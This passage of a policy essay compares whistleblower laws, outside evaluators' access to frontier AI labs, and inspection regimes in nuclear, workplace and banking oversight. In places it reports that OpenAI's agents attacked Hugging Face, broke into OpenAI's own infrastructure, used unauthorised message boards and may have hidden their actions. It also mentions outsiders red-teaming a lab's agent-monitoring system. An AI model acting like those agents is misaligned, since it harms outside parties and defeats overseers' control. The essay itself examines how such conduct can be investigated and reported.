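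The employee also has to choose a recipient that SB 53 covers. These are the state attorney general, "a federal authority", and people inside the company with authority over her or the power to investigate. The law doesn't define "a federal authority", but the phrase seems broad enough to include CAISI. The list omits California's Office of Emergency Services, although that office receives the companies' incident reports. It also omits journalists and outside evaluators, so SB 53 would not have covered any disclosures to METR or Redwood Research by the three researchers whom OpenAI fired in October 2026.

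If she has done all this, the company is not allowed to retaliate against her or to have a policy or contract that prevents such reports. Proving why the company acted is usually the hard part. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior OpenAI safety executive whom the company fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said her departure had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male colleague. She denies discriminating against him, and an outsider has no good way to tell who is right.

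SB 53 makes that proof easier. The employee has to show only that her report probably contributed to the company's decision. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have made the same decision anyway for legitimate reasons. A company that had documented an employee's poor work for months might still meet this demanding standard.

A court can order the company to pay the employee's legal fees. It can also issue an injunction that stops the retaliation while the case continues. When deciding whether to issue one, it must consider whether the company's conduct will frighten other covered employees. The injunction stays in force during an appeal. It may matter more to a researcher than damages, since she could otherwise wait years for a judgment while her knowledge of the lab's models went out of date.

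### Protections elsewhere

New York dropped its AI-specific whistleblower rules before they took effect. The original RAISE Act of December 2025 would have protected employees, contractors and corporate officers who reported safety concerns to the developer or the state attorney general. The March 2026 amendments deleted the whole section, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

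Even so, an engineer in New York may have better protection than one in California. Section 740 of New York's labour law covers all kinds of private employers and protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, even if the danger is not catastrophic. It covers former employees and many contractors, and its definition of a public body includes federal agencies in general, so a report to CAISI should qualify. But the worker must normally try to tell her employer first, unless, for example, the danger is imminent or she reasonably fears that her manager will destroy evidence.

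According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, Illinois's new AI law protects covered employees and requires internal reporting processes, but gives individuals no new right to sue. It also amends the Illinois Whistleblower Act to bar retaliation for good-faith reports that a developer has violated the AI law. The changes take effect on January 1, 2027. Since 2025 the Whistleblower Act has also covered reports of substantial and specific dangers, even when no law is broken.

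As introduced in the U.S. Senate in May 2025, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would protect current and former employees and independent contractors nationwide who report violations of federal law connected with AI. It would also cover reports of security lapses that might let someone steal the most advanced systems, and of a company's failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger.

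Sayidali and colleagues consider this coverage of lawful dangers the bill's defining feature, and it is much broader than SB 53's. But the bill's wording refers to a company's *failure to respond* to a danger, not to the danger itself. If a researcher called an official the day after discovering something alarming, her employer might argue that it hadn't failed to respond because it hadn't yet had time to. Congress could easily fix this by covering the danger too.

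The federal bill protects reports to managers, regulators, law-enforcement agencies, the US attorney general and members of Congress. CAISI is none of these, so a researcher who reported to its scientists might have less protection under the bill than under California's law.

Under the bill, a worker who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department and could go to federal court if the department hadn't decided within 180 days. She could win reinstatement, twice her lost pay, and compensation that includes legal fees. The bill gives her up to six years to sue, but it borrows the Labor Department's procedure for airline whistleblowers, which has a 90-day deadline for the first complaint. A worker who relied on the six-year limit could lose her claim.

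The bill was still pending on November 5, 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Grassley, its main sponsor, had tried in late September to pass it by unanimous consent, a procedure that any single senator can block. In June he and Chris Coons, a Democrat, had also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers were still circulating possible additions to the defence bill in November.

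The AI Whistleblower Protection Act has sponsors from both parties, and 22 groups wrote to back it, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office. A wider federal AI law might include similar protections but could weaken the state ones. Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* describes a House draft that would protect whistleblowers while overriding state laws on model development for three years. Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the draft, has since been reworking a bill called the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only weaker state AI laws, according to Lau and colleagues.

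The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields, and since August 2026 it has also covered breaches of the AI Act. It protects employees, contractors, shareholders and job applicants, among others. It does not protect people who report a danger that involves no breach of the rules. But the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so ignoring a serious danger may be a breach.

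The AI Office opened an online tool for such reports in November 2025. An engineer can write anonymously in any official EU language, attach documents, and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. This lets officials who can't summon her for an interview about a model question her in writing, as long as she keeps replying. The tool accepts reports from anywhere, but the Directive's protection takes effect through national laws, which would probably do little to protect an engineer fired in San Francisco.

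| Law | Workers covered | Lawful dangers covered? | Outside recipients | Waivers barred? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Only catastrophic risks | State attorney general; a federal authority | Policies and contracts that prevent protected reports |
| New York, general labour law | Employees, former employees and many contractors | Yes, if substantial and specific | Public bodies, including federal agencies | Not expressly |
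| Illinois, AI law and Whistleblower Act | Covered employees under the AI law; employees generally under the Whistleblower Act | Yes, under the Whistleblower Act | Government and law-enforcement agencies | Company rules against reporting violations |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not yet law) | Current and former employees and contractors | Yes, if the company fails to respond properly | Regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress | Yes, including compulsory arbitration before a claim |
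| EU Whistleblower Directive | Employees, contractors, shareholders, applicants and others | No, though ignoring a systemic risk may be a breach | National authorities; EU bodies, including the AI Office | Yes, including compulsory arbitration before a claim |

### A researcher who reports a concealed risk

Suppose a safety researcher in San Francisco finds that a new model gives expert-level help with making a dangerous pathogen. Her managers leave the result out of the public report that SB 53 requires and describe the risk as low. She calls the state attorney general's hotline.

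The law protects her well. Testing for such dangers is her job, so she is a covered employee. She has reasonable cause to believe both that the model poses a catastrophic risk and that the company has published a false statement about it. The law covers reports to the attorney general. Because she suspects a violation of law, the federal trade-secret immunity should also apply if she explains the test in confidence. If the company fires her a week later, the timing will help her show that the report contributed to the decision.

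She has less protection if the managers publish the result honestly and release the model anyway. SB 53 still covers her, because it doesn't require a violation when the danger is catastrophic. But the trade-secret immunity no longer applies, because she doesn't suspect anyone of breaking the law. She would be safer telling officials what the model can do without explaining how the company built it.

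A colleague who works on the company's phone app and saw the same result has less protection, because SB 53 doesn't treat him as a covered employee. California's general whistleblower law protects him if he reports the false statement to a government agency, because the statement is a violation, but not if he reports only the danger, which breaks no law. If he worked in the company's New York office, he could probably report either, though he might have to tell his manager first.

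### An engineer who answers a question

Now suppose a CAISI scientist emails an engineer at the same company to ask how much AI is speeding up her team's research. She replies that experiments that took a week last year now take a day, and that the team has stopped reviewing most of the code its models write. She doesn't think anything is wrong. Her manager finds her reply and fires her for breaking her confidentiality agreement.

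She probably has no protection under any of these laws. Rule 21F-17(a) doesn't apply because she wasn't reporting a possible securities violation. SB 53 requires reasonable cause to believe there is a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law, and she believed neither. New York and Illinois would require her to believe in at least a substantial danger or a violation. The trade-secret immunity doesn't apply either, because neither she nor the scientist was looking into a suspected violation.

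Employees' legal protection depends little on whether the official asked first. California's general law protects employees who provide information to a public body conducting an investigation, hearing or inquiry, but only if they reasonably believe that the information discloses a violation. The federal bill would protect people who assist an investigation by Congress, the Justice Department, or a regulatory or law-enforcement agency, but only if the investigation relates to a violation or a security lapse. Answering a testing centre's general question about progress meets neither condition.

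Most Californian employers can dismiss staff for almost any reason that the law doesn't forbid, so the company may be able to dismiss her even if a judge doubted that a remark about working speed was a trade secret. The company might decide not to punish her, but the scientist can't protect her by promising that she won't get into trouble.

An engineer who knows this has an incentive to answer only when she can describe something as a danger. Officials would then hear mostly about emergencies and suspected crimes, and little about ordinary progress, which the regular interviews proposed by Wasil and colleagues were largely meant to cover.

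### Leaks, mistaken alarms and secrets

Companies may object that stronger protection would give leakers a legal excuse. But the laws on reporting to government protect reports only to particular recipients, so they give little support to someone who leaks to a newspaper or a competitor. The EU Directive also allows public disclosure, but only in some cases, such as when the danger is imminent.

Officials' handling of the information is a greater concern. SB 53 exempts employees' reports from California's public-records law. The attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. That duty leaves him a lot of discretion, and every additional reader makes a leak more likely.

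The federal bill carries a bigger risk because it protects disclosures to any member of Congress. Members vary in how well they guard secrets, and the Constitution protects them from prosecution for what they say in debate. Congress could require workers to take the most sensitive technical details to a few designated committees, much as it does for some classified complaints by intelligence staff. A worker should still be able to tell her own representative that a problem exists.

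Some staff will also raise false alarms, and a company may then spend weeks answering officials' questions about a problem that doesn't exist. The laws allow for reasonable mistakes because engineers can rarely be certain of a danger before it causes harm. A report doesn't stop a product launch by itself, since officials can check it against the logs and ask other people first. But checking takes time, and a small agency could easily receive more reports than it can investigate.

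Companies might also call a phrase like "substantial and specific danger" too vague. Sayidali and colleagues reply that federal law has used this standard for decades to protect government employees, and that courts haven't required a catastrophe before someone may speak up. Judges have considered how likely, how imminent and how serious the harm was. These factors should exclude a general fear that some future model will be dangerous. They are less helpful when a current model produces a strange result, because experts may disagree widely about how likely harm is.

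An employee who expects to lose her job could file a report to protect herself. SB 53 lets a company discipline her for conduct unrelated to her claim, but the company must meet a high standard of proof if the case goes to court. Some managers would probably keep a poor employee to avoid a lawsuit. Unlike the SEC's programme, the federal bill offers no cash rewards, so staff have less reason to exaggerate but also less reason to risk their careers by reporting.

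The last worry is that an employee will hand over far more than officials need. She can usually describe the problem without revealing the model's design, and name the test logs that would confirm it. An agency with the power to demand those logs can then get them from the company, so she also won't have to defend copying them.

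## Voluntary agreements and evaluators inside the labs

Labs can also give outsiders access voluntarily. Since 2024 five companies have agreed to let CAISI test their models, and in autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside researchers work on their internal systems. But the government agreements mainly cover models. The outsiders who question engineers at length mostly work for non-profits and private firms, on terms that the labs largely control.

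### What CAISI gets by agreement

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024, when CAISI was still the AI Safety Institute. According to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*, they promised the institute access to major new models before and after release, and agreed to work with it on testing and reducing risks. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) still described such agreements as voluntary.

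The May 2026 agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI cover access to models, including models with reduced safeguards, but not access to staff. CAISI deleted the announcement, which made the terms harder to find.

CAISI's scientists presumably talk to some lab employees, at least to learn how to run an unfamiliar model. But FedScoop's account of the 2024 agreements mentions no right to interview anyone, and the companies don't appear to have published the full texts. It is therefore unclear whether CAISI can ask for a particular engineer, whether a lawyer or policy manager joins the calls, and whether the scientists may ask about anything except the model they are testing. A lab could let CAISI choose whom to interview, keep lawyers and policy managers off the calls, and allow broader questions without any change in the law.

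The White House's voluntary framework of August 2026 is even harder to assess, because officials showed it to the companies but didn't publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes it from press reports and an unnamed source. Developers may submit a model for up to 30 days before release, and officials from several parts of the administration review it. The government reportedly wants models that are nearly ready to launch. By then the staff have made most of the decisions that an official might want to ask about. A company may also have no reason to submit a model that it never plans to release, such as the internal one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

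Nolan also cites an Axios report that during the review "employees would be limited from accessing models". She takes "employees" to mean the company's own staff. If she is right, officials who noticed something odd in a model would have to ask engineers who could no longer use it freely.

On September 29 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported that the one-page accord includes independent evaluation as one of four safety measures but has no rules for carrying it out. Trump has called the accord "morally binding", but that does not make it enforceable. The accord leaves evaluation to outside organisations, so it does not increase officials' own contact with company staff.

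### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI had already invited three outside reviewers to examine one incident, its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. The reviewers were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked for METR as a contractor. They spent six days at the company over three visits. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes the terms of their access in unusual detail, so it is a good test of what outsiders can learn when a lab invites them in.

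The two sides agreed on seven questions on July 29, the day the first visit began. Most were about what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI added one about whether the test had encouraged the misbehaviour. The reviewers agreed not to examine the company's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned fixes. The review also excluded earlier incidents in training and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure. None of the questions covered when OpenAI's staff noticed the misbehaviour or why the tests continued, both of which Hawley later wanted to know.

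OpenAI originally planned a single two-day visit. It supplied about 285 transcripts of agents' activity, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. The reviewers pointed out that the data was incomplete, and on their third visit they got nearly 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for data. They also couldn't query the internal model that was mainly involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and closed to its own researchers too.

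The reviewers had more success getting access to staff. They asked to speak to researchers who were investigating the attack, and questioned nine of them in some depth about the agents' behaviour and how OpenAI had put the data together. The reviewers found them forthcoming. Several mentioned that the unauthorised message boards predated the period under review. But these researchers were not necessarily the people on duty when the attack happened.

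OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the review. It removed some figures and allowed only thirty quotations from the agents' raw reasoning. The reviewers' private report to the company had contained more than a hundred, so they paraphrased some of the others. They also revised the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after OpenAI's comments. They said that, apart from the redactions noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

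The three reviewers had six days and more than a thousand very long transcripts, too many to read themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. OpenAI provided about $400,000 in free credits for this. Other copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages and made mistakes that the reviewers didn't catch for some time. The reviewers expect that other mistakes remain. According to The Decoder, METR had estimated that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months.

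The reviewers also admitted to a conflict. They knew their report might discourage labs from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident, and this influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted it. They stand by their conclusions, and there is no sign that they hid anything important. Still, a government investigator with a legal right to return wouldn't face the same pressure.

### Who chooses the evaluators, and what they can open

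In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a lab with some of the access an employee has. Altman soon promised that OpenAI would also give evaluators "employee-like access". The value of these promises depends on who picks the evaluators, which systems they can open, which staff they may question, what they may publish and who can end the arrangement.

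Both companies choose their own evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should be experts on frontier models and should hold no equity in the lab they assess. METR is more independent than most evaluators. It takes no payment for its risk assessments, though it accepts free access to models, and in August it reported about $71 million in new funding commitments, so it can afford to turn down a bad offer. But it still needs access, which only the lab can grant. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that the labs' control over access gives them leverage over what evaluators report.

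On November 16, OpenAI announced METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its first four evaluators. In many cases OpenAI approves each member of the team, according to Mother Jones. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

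METR's access at Anthropic is much broader than its access at OpenAI. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, model architecture or legally privileged information. The exclusion for privileged information could keep METR from reading an incident review that Anthropic's lawyers ran.

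OpenAI sets access separately for each evaluation. According to the announcement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, evaluators may get saved versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with researchers, depending on the subject. METR's first assessment covers only OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is less than METR had proposed. As thezvi points out, none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

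Even narrow access can produce useful results. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee had done similar work at Anthropic in March. OpenAI's engineers might eventually have found the weaknesses themselves, but outside testing is a small burden compared with a second Hugging Face attack.

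Much less is known about Faculty, an AI company owned by Accenture. In September Anthropic announced Faculty as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty's work will include testing models, attacking them to find weaknesses and checking whether they behave as intended. In October the two companies were still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report. Anthropic says its partnerships with evaluators other than METR are at an early stage and involve more limited access.

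### Which staff they may question

Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. An engineer who answers METR's questions is therefore doing what her employer encourages. For a review of one of Anthropic's risk reports in 2025, METR had already interviewed key employees and read an unredacted draft of the company's internal review.

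The day before Anthropic announced the new arrangement, METR proposed that labs allow private interviews with staff. Reuters doesn't report whether Anthropic agreed to private interviews. Encouraging staff to talk helps, but it doesn't stop a manager from joining the conversation or asking about it later.

OpenAI's rules are stricter. Apollo may talk to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report. Evaluators can ask OpenAI for access to more people. But a worried engineer who isn't on the list can't talk to Apollo in confidence, because OpenAI will hear about her before she has explained the problem. Few engineers are likely to try after the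 dismissals of October 2026.

Apollo also can't publish anything based on a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule works well enough for facts that also appear in a log, but badly for facts that were never written down, such as a disagreement among scientists before a release.

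Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI's announcement seems to support this. In it, the company promises Apollo and Transluce access to researchers "who can provide context", but lists only models and records in its description of METR's first assessment. Von Arx also said that none of the evaluators can read employees' messages to one another on the company's internal Slack.

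Korbak, one of the researchers OpenAI fired, called Altman's promise of employee-like access an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to quietly walk back. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Korbak has obvious reasons to be critical, but the published terms support his main point, since evaluators need permission to speak to OpenAI staff and few employees do.

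### The dispute over publication

Until recently, labs had final approval over most of what evaluators published about them. In June 2026, METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the public summary (METR 2026). For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies shared their most capable internal models and a lot of private information, then decided which parts of that information METR could disclose.

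Amodei wrote in September that embedded evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. In mid-October, however, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over publication. Two unnamed people familiar with the talks said the companies were still asking for strict editorial control on October 5. The companies feared that evaluators could reveal trade secrets or take them to a rival. One of the two people said the companies had also discussed having lab employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once.

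Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said it redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

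These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic's answer confirms that it wanted a right of approval over some evaluators, and one of Reuters' sources said Anthropic's talks with other evaluators had moved on by October 8. OpenAI's denial is narrow, because a company that can redact any confidential information has a good deal of control even if it doesn't approve the full text. Reuters also saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the lab's consent. The main difficulty is that the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. For example, how a lab trains a model to hide less of its reasoning would interest both a safety researcher and a competitor.

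Anthropic settled on three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit in this tier that works on biological risks, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. METR, in the top tier, has similar publication rights and employee-like access. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require "narrowly defined" redactions, and METR may challenge these in public without revealing what the company removed.

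METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers how much AI is speeding up the company's research, one of the subjects that Wasil and colleagues wanted officials to ask about every month. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR included a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

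The redactions don't look very narrow. UA.News described the categories as including customer data, privileged information and model architecture, but METR wrote that Anthropic could redact any non-public information in the report. Perhaps the terms for this assessment were different. Anthropic also has a serious reason for redacting, because a detailed account of how to speed up AI research could help everyone do it. But readers have to trust METR's judgement on the central question, and METR admits that much of the redacted evidence could support more than one interpretation.

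### How long evaluators may stay

A lab that dislikes an evaluator's questions can let a short contract expire, so it may not have to expel anyone. Apollo's team of six has four months at OpenAI, and Transluce has six weeks. OpenAI and Transluce intend to add about eight more weeks in early 2027, while METR's second assessment at OpenAI depends on whether the two agree on its scope. Reuters gives no end date for METR's work at Anthropic, but no law seems to require the company to keep METR on.

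More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter in September that set out minimum conditions for evaluators: independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. If a lab retaliated, it would probably do so by not renewing the evaluator's contract, and its motive would be very hard to prove.

| Arrangement | Systems | Staff | Publication | Length |
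|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Roughly what internal risk teams can open, with exceptions | Company encourages staff to share | No veto, but redactions that METR may dispute | No end date reported |
| Anthropic and Faculty | Undecided in October | Not reported | Undecided in October | Not reported |
| OpenAI and Apollo | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems | Approved employees | Two reports, subject to redaction and to the rule on employees' statements | Four months |
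| OpenAI and METR | Models and records from one training run | Not specified | OpenAI may redact confidential information | Not reported |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Selected models, alignment tests and their results | Approved researchers | Nothing public about internal-only models | Six weeks, perhaps eight more |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Model internals and training runs | Not reported | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings | Not reported |

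### What an evaluator can tell a government

Officials can read whatever evaluators publish and can ask for more. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the US Senate on the Hugging Face attack in September 2026. METR also works with UK AISI and gives technical assistance to the EU's AI Office, so its staff already know many of the officials who would want to hear from them.

Those staff may not be free to share what they know. METR (2026) sorts non-public information from labs and governments into six levels of confidentiality, and restricts the most sensitive to a small group even within METR. A METR researcher who is helping the AI Office could therefore know exactly what the Office needs to ask a lab but be unable to tell it. The contract that Reuters saw restricts publication, but it isn't clear whether privately briefing an official would break it. An evaluator who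 depends on the lab for access has good reason not to take that risk.

The law lets evaluators disclose some information to the government. A confidentiality agreement doesn't excuse them from a valid subpoena, and the FTC's investigation reportedly extends to METR. The federal immunity for trade secrets isn't limited to a company's employees, so it should cover an evaluator who tells an official in confidence about a suspected violation of law. But SB 53 protects employees of the lab. If an evaluator reported a catastrophic but lawful danger and the lab then ended her access, she probably couldn't use SB 53 against it.

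Labs could solve much of this by consenting to disclosure. Anthropic redacted METR's report to avoid helping other developers, but CAISI isn't a developer, and its staff can go to prison for disclosing trade secrets. Anthropic could let METR show CAISI the full version in a secure room. It could also give METR standing permission to tell a named official about any serious danger. The companies may already do something like this privately, but no published account describes it.

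Evaluators have several advantages over officials in questioning lab staff. METR's six researchers can spend months at Anthropic and ask engineers follow-up questions, while an agency as small as CAISI would struggle to spare staff for that. METR can also ask a hundred researchers the same question without approval from the White House budget office, unless an agency has commissioned it to. If CAISI paid METR to ask CAISI's questions, the Paperwork Reduction Act would probably require that approval.

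An evaluator can't make a lab do anything. Anthropic has compared its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison is fair for access, but bank examiners work for an agency that can order changes, and a bank can't choose a different agency or wait for a contract to expire. METR can only publish its findings, with redactions.

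Officials can also have different priorities. The FTC may want to know whether a company misled its customers, and a security agency may want to know today whether a model can break into power grids. Neither is likely to be satisfied with a report about one training run that an evaluator and a lab agree on several weeks later. The reports are more useful for deciding what to ask next. For instance, CAISI could use METR's table of redacted evidence as a list of things to request from Anthropic, though Anthropic is free to refuse.

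## Inspectors with a standing right to question staff

US officials who regulate nuclear power, workplace safety and banking may routinely question a company's employees, even if no one has opened an investigation. A nuclear plant can't dismiss its resident inspector and a bank can't choose a more lenient examiner, whereas an AI lab can let an evaluator's contract expire. Lawmakers who want a similar arrangement for frontier AI could draw on all three regimes. They could also learn from the regimes' failures, since officials in each have missed serious dangers despite having the power to ask about them.

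### Nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed full-time resident inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. Section 50.70 of its regulations, as reproduced by FindLaw, requires each plant to give them a rent-free office with "visual and acoustic privacy". Inspectors who show identification and meet the security and radiation rules get the same immediate access as regular employees. Plant staff may not tell one another that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to.

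According to eCFR's *Consultation with workers during inspections*, inspectors may talk privately with workers about radiation protection and other matters covered by the plant's licence and the NRC's rules. A worker may also privately tell an inspector about a condition that she thinks has contributed to a violation. NRC's *Presence of representatives of licensees and regulated entities, and workers during inspections* allows company representatives to accompany inspectors during other phases of an inspection, but not during these private talks.

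These rules stop the company from choosing who answers. The inspector's daily presence probably helps too, because a worker who chats with a familiar inspector doesn't look like an informant. Another NRC rule, section 50.7, bars employment agreements that discourage workers from giving the agency information about possible violations or other matters within its responsibility. A similar rule for AI companies could protect an engineer who describes ordinary progress and doesn't suspect any wrongdoing.

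None of these rules forces a worker to answer an informal question. If she declines, the NRC can subpoena her, and she may then bring a lawyer of her choice. Under eCFR's *Sequestration of witnesses and exclusion of counsel in interviews conducted under subpoena*, officials normally keep witnesses apart. They can exclude a lawyer who represents several interests only if they have concrete evidence that his presence would obstruct the investigation. The NRC originally wanted more freedom to exclude such lawyers. In *Sequestration of Witnesses Interviewed Under Subpoena*, it worried that employees might be less candid when their employer had effectively picked their lawyer. In 1991 the federal appeals court in Washington held that the first version of the rule made exclusion too easy.

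The NRC had resident inspectors at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, but their access didn't prevent a near-disaster. In March 2002 workers discovered that leaking acid had eaten a roughly football-sized hole into the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold back the pressure. The Government Accountability Office concluded in 2004 that the NRC should have caught the corrosion, and that its inspectors had seen signs of the problem without recognising what they meant.

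An agency can also keep its access rights and use them less. In March 2026 the NRC voted for changes that, with earlier and proposed ones, cut baseline inspection hours by 38% (NRC, *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*). In April it approved plans to spend about half as much on security inspections (NRC). The agency dropped five resident-inspector procedures that had found few problems (Morgan Lewis, *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process*, 2026). The NRC says plants have become safer over 25 years, which is a reasonable argument for fewer checks. Frontier labs have no comparable safety record, so an AI law might need to set a minimum amount of inspection as well as a right to inspect.

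### Ordinary workplaces

Under 29 U.S.C. 657, federal workplace-safety inspectors may enter a workplace at reasonable times and "question privately" any employer, owner, operator, agent or employee. The employer can send a representative on the tour of the premises but can't insist on joining the private conversations. It is a crime to give a company unauthorized advance notice of an inspection.

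This power lets inspectors question staff without a manager or company lawyer in the room. Workplace-safety law already applies to frontier labs because they are employers, though in California a state agency with similar powers does most of the inspecting. An inspector could take an OpenAI engineer aside to ask about faulty wiring in a server room, but couldn't use the same power to ask what a new model might do to the public.

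The engineer could decline to talk, but the agency can compel testimony. The statute doesn't mention lawyers in these private conversations. In practice, inspectors generally let an employee bring a representative, and company lawyers usually attend when inspectors question managers, because managers' statements may bind the company. Many senior researchers also manage people, so a lab could use the same argument to have its lawyers attend many interviews.

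Protection from retaliation is weak. A worker has only 30 days to complain to the Labor Department, and if the department decides not to sue, she can't bring the federal claim herself.

The regime failed at BP's refinery in Texas City, where an explosion killed 15 workers and injured 180 in March 2005. The US Chemical Safety Board found that federal inspectors had visited several times in earlier years, mainly after fatal accidents, but had not prioritized planned inspections of the refinery's process safety despite warning signs. The inspectors could have questioned the operators at any time about the risk of an explosion. Inspectors of AI companies could make a similar mistake by asking only about incidents that have already happened.

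### Banks

Bank examiners have the broadest powers of the three. Federal law requires a full on-site examination of most banks every 12 to 18 months, and supervision of the largest banks is continuous. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned a team of 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest bank holding companies, according to *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. Such teams spend most of their time reading reports, including some daily ones. They also meet people at the bank, from board members to business specialists, and ask questions like "How did you get comfortable with that decision?"

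12 U.S.C. 1820(c) lets the banking agencies take sworn testimony about any matter in a bank's affairs. An employee who testifies has the usual privilege against self-incrimination and right to a lawyer. In an ordinary meeting with examiners, she could probably decline to answer, but that would strain the bank's relations with its regulator. Another statute protects bank employees who give a banking agency information about possible violations, gross mismanagement or a substantial and specific danger to the public.

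A company that shows a privileged document to one outsider normally risks having to show it to others, including people who are suing it, and this worries lab lawyers. Banking law avoids the problem through 12 U.S.C. 1828(x), which lets a bank give privileged information to a banking agency during supervision and keep the privilege against everyone else. A similar rule for AI would let a lab show officials its lawyers' review of an incident and still withhold it from plaintiffs. The statute doesn't expressly require banks to hand over privileged material. Regulators have claimed that they can demand it, but some bank lawyers disagree.

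Inspectors' right to question staff did not prevent Silicon Valley Bank from failing. The bank's assets tripled between 2019 and 2021, and it put much of the money into long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose. On March 9, 2023, customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and the bank failed the next day.

That April, the Federal Reserve published its own review, led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision. The review blamed the bank's board and managers first. It also found that supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank had become as it grew and had not done enough to make it fix the problems they found. When it failed, the bank had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as its peers. Supervisors had started preparing an enforcement agreement in 2022 but hadn't finished it.

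Some of the reasons lay inside the Federal Reserve. Its staff told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before reaching a conclusion. Between 2016 and 2022, its supervisory headcount fell by 3% while the assets of the banks it supervised grew by 37%. More interviews at Silicon Valley Bank might have helped a little, but examiners already had enough information to act sooner.

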